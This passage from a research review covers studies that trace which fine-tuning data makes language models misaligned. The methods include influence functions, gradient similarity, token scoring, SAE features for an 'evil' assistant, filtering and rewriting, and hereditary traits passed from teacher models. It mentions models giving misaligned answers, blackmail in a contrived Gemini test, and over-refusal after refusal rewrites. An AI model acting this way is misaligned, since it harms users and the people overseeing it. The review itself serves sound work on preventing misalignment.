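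WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, classified all the advice as unsafe, but its ratings predicted the effect of removing examples much less well than influence did. When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. (AUC is the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one.) Influence functions with EK-FAC had a lower AUC of 0.917 but were at least as good at changing the misalignment rate.

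The scores also tracked the data's effect on misalignment across their whole range. Paulo and colleagues split the data into ten groups by score and trained a model on each. Compared with random groups of the same size, the most influential group raised misalignment by about 20 percentage points, and the least influential lowered it by about as much. A simple cosine similarity between gradients at the final checkpoint worked nearly as well as EK-FAC.

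Removing a random fifth of the bad advice made almost no difference to misalignment, and removing the weakest fifth made the model more misaligned. If every example simply added to misalignment, removing any fifth should have reduced it. The average strength of the remaining examples seems to matter more than their number. The weakest examples weren't harmless, though, because training on them alone still produced a misaligned model.

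Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned the narrow task. Training on the least influential fifth reduced the rate of bad advice in the original domain from about 95% to just under 80%. A judge's ratings of overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by those ratings worked less well than choosing them by influence. Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

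The ranking doesn't transfer fully between models. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models usually had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. On the career and education data, scores from some pairs of models were negatively correlated, while scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. One model may learn a lot from a piece of advice that another had mostly learned already, so scores from a small or public model are a poor substitute for scores from the model being audited.

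### Insecure code and harmful answers

If training on insecure code makes a model harmful in general, the code's gradients might point the same way as those of harmful answers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues tested this in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) with 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models that had already become misaligned, then scored each program by its gradient's average similarity to the gradients of those answers. To save compute, they used only the last four blocks of layers in each model and left out the curvature correction.

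| Model that supplied the gradients | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate insecure code from secure code no better than chance. Mistral's result is strong and Qwen's is weak. When Mistral's harmful answers were the target, the Qwen model's gradients ranked secure code as more similar to those answers than insecure code about three quarters of the time.

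The low scores before fine-tuning make the method less promising for prevention. A developer screening a dataset has only the original model, whose gradients showed little connection between the code and the harmful behavior. The method may be more useful for investigating a model that is already misaligned.

Even the Mistral result has another possible explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote the harmful answers, and it had also learned to write insecure code. It therefore assigns a high probability to both, which alone might make their gradients similar. Using the same model's harmless answers as the target would help test this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also didn't retrain the misaligned models without the highest-scoring programs.

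They did retrain models in a second experiment, on more ordinary safety problems. Using gradients from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples by similarity to a set of unsafe responses and removed the top 20%. The success rate of an automated jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an OLMo model. Removing the examples that a language-model judge rated least safe made little difference. When 40% of the data was removed, the Llama model was as vulnerable as before. In this experiment, scores from one small model did help other models, perhaps because unsafe responses are more directly connected to jailbreaks than insecure code is to views about humanity.

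### Scoring tokens along the weight change

The nearest thing to a retraining test of direction-based scores comes from a study of single tokens. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that bad medical advice had made misaligned, and used the whole weight change Δθ as their direction. Near the base model, moving a small distance along Δθ changes the log-probability of a token at the rate

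∇log p(token)·Δθ

Apart from constants, this is the token's contribution to movement along the weight difference, evaluated at the base model. Masud and Parvez estimated it by moving a quarter of the way along Δθ, but they ranked tokens by the full change in log-probability between the base and fine-tuned models. By this measure, a token whose probability rises from 10% to 40% scores log 4, or about 1.4. The full change had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the quarter-step estimate. The method requires only a few forward passes through the model and no gradients.

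They then trained a fresh model with 1 billion parameters on the same text but ignored the loss on the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores. Those tokens stayed in the text as context. They repeated the procedure with Qwen models.

| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama | Misaligned answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% ignored | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% ignored | 0.4% | 0.1% |

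The effect is large, and it carried over from a larger model to a smaller one of the same family. But the base model also tended to assign low probability to high-scoring tokens, so ignoring them removed much more of the loss than ignoring random tokens did. The new Llama model's perplexity on unseen bad advice doubled from 6.3 to 12.5, so it had also learned less of the narrow task. A random mask that removed the same amount of loss would be a fairer control. Each condition also used only one training run.

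In Llama, medical words were rare among the top tokens. Words that made the advice sound certain, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", were overrepresented. Even when Masud and Parvez compared only tokens that were about equally surprising, these words were typically almost twice as common among the top tokens as among all tokens. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding of a link between overconfidence and influence. In Qwen, most of the pattern disappeared under the same comparison.

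The scores measure which tokens the weight change favoured, but they don't show what would happen without those tokens. Because Δθ is the model's total weight change, the experiment also doesn't show whether the leading singular directions alone would have identified the same tokens.

### Web pages about villains

If fine-tuning only strengthens a malicious character already present in the model, the character must come from earlier data. Vetter and colleagues looked for that data. In four models, they compared versions fine-tuned on good and bad advice, and used SAEs to find the features that bad advice had strengthened. One such feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant. Artificially activating it made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice had made at most 35% misaligned.

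They next ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated these features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Training a model on the top 1,000 pages for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases, so the search had found relevant text.

Vetter and colleagues turned the pages into prompts and responses, keeping the human wording, and trained three models on them. This did not make the models misaligned. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6%, and where it reached that level, 32% of the answers were incoherent. Misalignment rose to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B after training on new prompts and responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages. Gemma 2 9B reached 10.8% after training on pairs based on the pages found for Gemma 3. Both models stayed mostly coherent.

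The subject matter still made a difference. Synthetic pairs based on random web pages gave Gemma 3 a rate of 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected pages at the same setting. But the subject matter wasn't sufficient without the form or phrasing of a model-written answer. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the form or the phrasing mattered, because the synthetic pairs changed both.

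They also didn't establish that the pages taught the models these features. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so the pages came from a similar public collection. Vector Filter also ranks pages by activity, which identifies text the model already associates with a feature. That text may differ from the text that created the feature. Testing the link would require pretraining a model without such pages.

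### Four changes that give different answers

All these studies try to say which data is responsible, but they change the data in different ways. Let m(x, y) be the amount by which training on prompt x with response y strengthens a behaviour. If effects simply added up, the changes would compare as follows:

| Change | Predicted effect on the behaviour | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the example | −m(x, y) | Does the behaviour depend on this example, given the rest? |
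| Multiply its weight by α | (α − 1)m(x, y) | Would more or less of the same lesson matter? |
| Rewrite its response as y′ | m(x, y′) − m(x, y) | What could this prompt teach instead? |
| Replace the teacher for every prompt | Σ [m(x, y′) − m(x, y)] | Does the behaviour come from the source of the responses? |

An example with m = 0 has no effect when a developer drops or reweights it, but it can have a large effect when rewritten. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then either deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, keeping the order of the data fixed.

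Deleting or upweighting the examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and varying the weight didn't produce a steady trend. Rewriting the same examples as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models abstain less. These effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

A second experiment, on refusing unsafe requests, allows a direct comparison. The table gives the safety scores of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Training on the unmodified data gave a score of 0.841. The selected examples were chosen using influence functions to predict which ones would strengthen refusal.

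| Change | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, when it should have lowered it more. Doubling their weight lowered the score instead of raising it as expected. Rewriting the examples moved the score in the intended direction each time.

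However, much of the effect of rewriting comes from the new text. Rewriting random examples as compliance still cut the score by a quarter. On a different set of jailbreak prompts, random and selected examples did almost equally well, with scores of 0.346 and 0.334. A successful rewrite therefore shows that an example is a good place to teach the model something new, but it is weak evidence that the original response caused the old behaviour. Rewriting selected examples as refusals also halved the model's score on XSTest, which checks for excessive refusal of harmless requests. Luo and colleagues didn't test emergent misalignment, where the opposite response is less obvious.

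### When filtering fails

Dropping examples works best when the behaviour has a separate source. Rosser and Lee created such a case by mixing 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then tried several methods of removing half of the mixture.

| How they chose 6,000 examples to remove | Financial examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
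| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Changes in activity | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge easily did best, because risky financial advice is easy to distinguish from ordinary conversation. That doesn't contradict the findings of Paulo and colleagues, whose hardest test contained only bad advice. The activity-based method removed fewer financial examples than EK-FAC, but the resulting misalignment rate was half as high. This again suggests that it matters which bad examples remain, though differences between training runs may explain some of the gap.

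The same methods mostly failed on a more realistic dataset. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo model on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove habits such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. Filtering worked reliably only for refusal. For the other habits, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples was generally no better than removing random ones. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling", yet filtering out 10% of the data didn't make the model use such phrases less.

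Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character, and that almost any assistant data would bring them out. If they are right, no small group of examples is necessary, so every removal score should be close to zero, even if fine-tuning as a whole makes the habits appear.

Changing the examples didn't always help either. After bold formatting was stripped from the training data, the model still used bold as often as before. A commenter on Rosser and Lee's post reported that changing the right data did reduce bolding in a quick replication, so this result is less certain than the others.

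Google DeepMind's interpretability team found the same problem in Gemini. Its June 2026 post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that filtering out responses with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly. The post examines three traits in a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. To measure date confusion, the team used 800 prompts asking Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026.

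The post calls these traits hereditary. If a model inherits a trait from the teacher model that wrote its training responses, all of those responses may carry traces of it, including ones where no reader would notice it. Dropping the worst prompts would still leave that teacher's answers to the rest. Having a different teacher answer all the same prompts would remove the common source.

Work on subliminal learning supports this reasoning, because Anthropic found that language-model classifiers couldn't reliably detect the traits that a teacher's data passed on. Changing the teacher may not work either, since Phantom Transfer passed attitudes between model families. But it is worth trying when filtering has failed, because scoring examples individually can't reveal a cause they all share.
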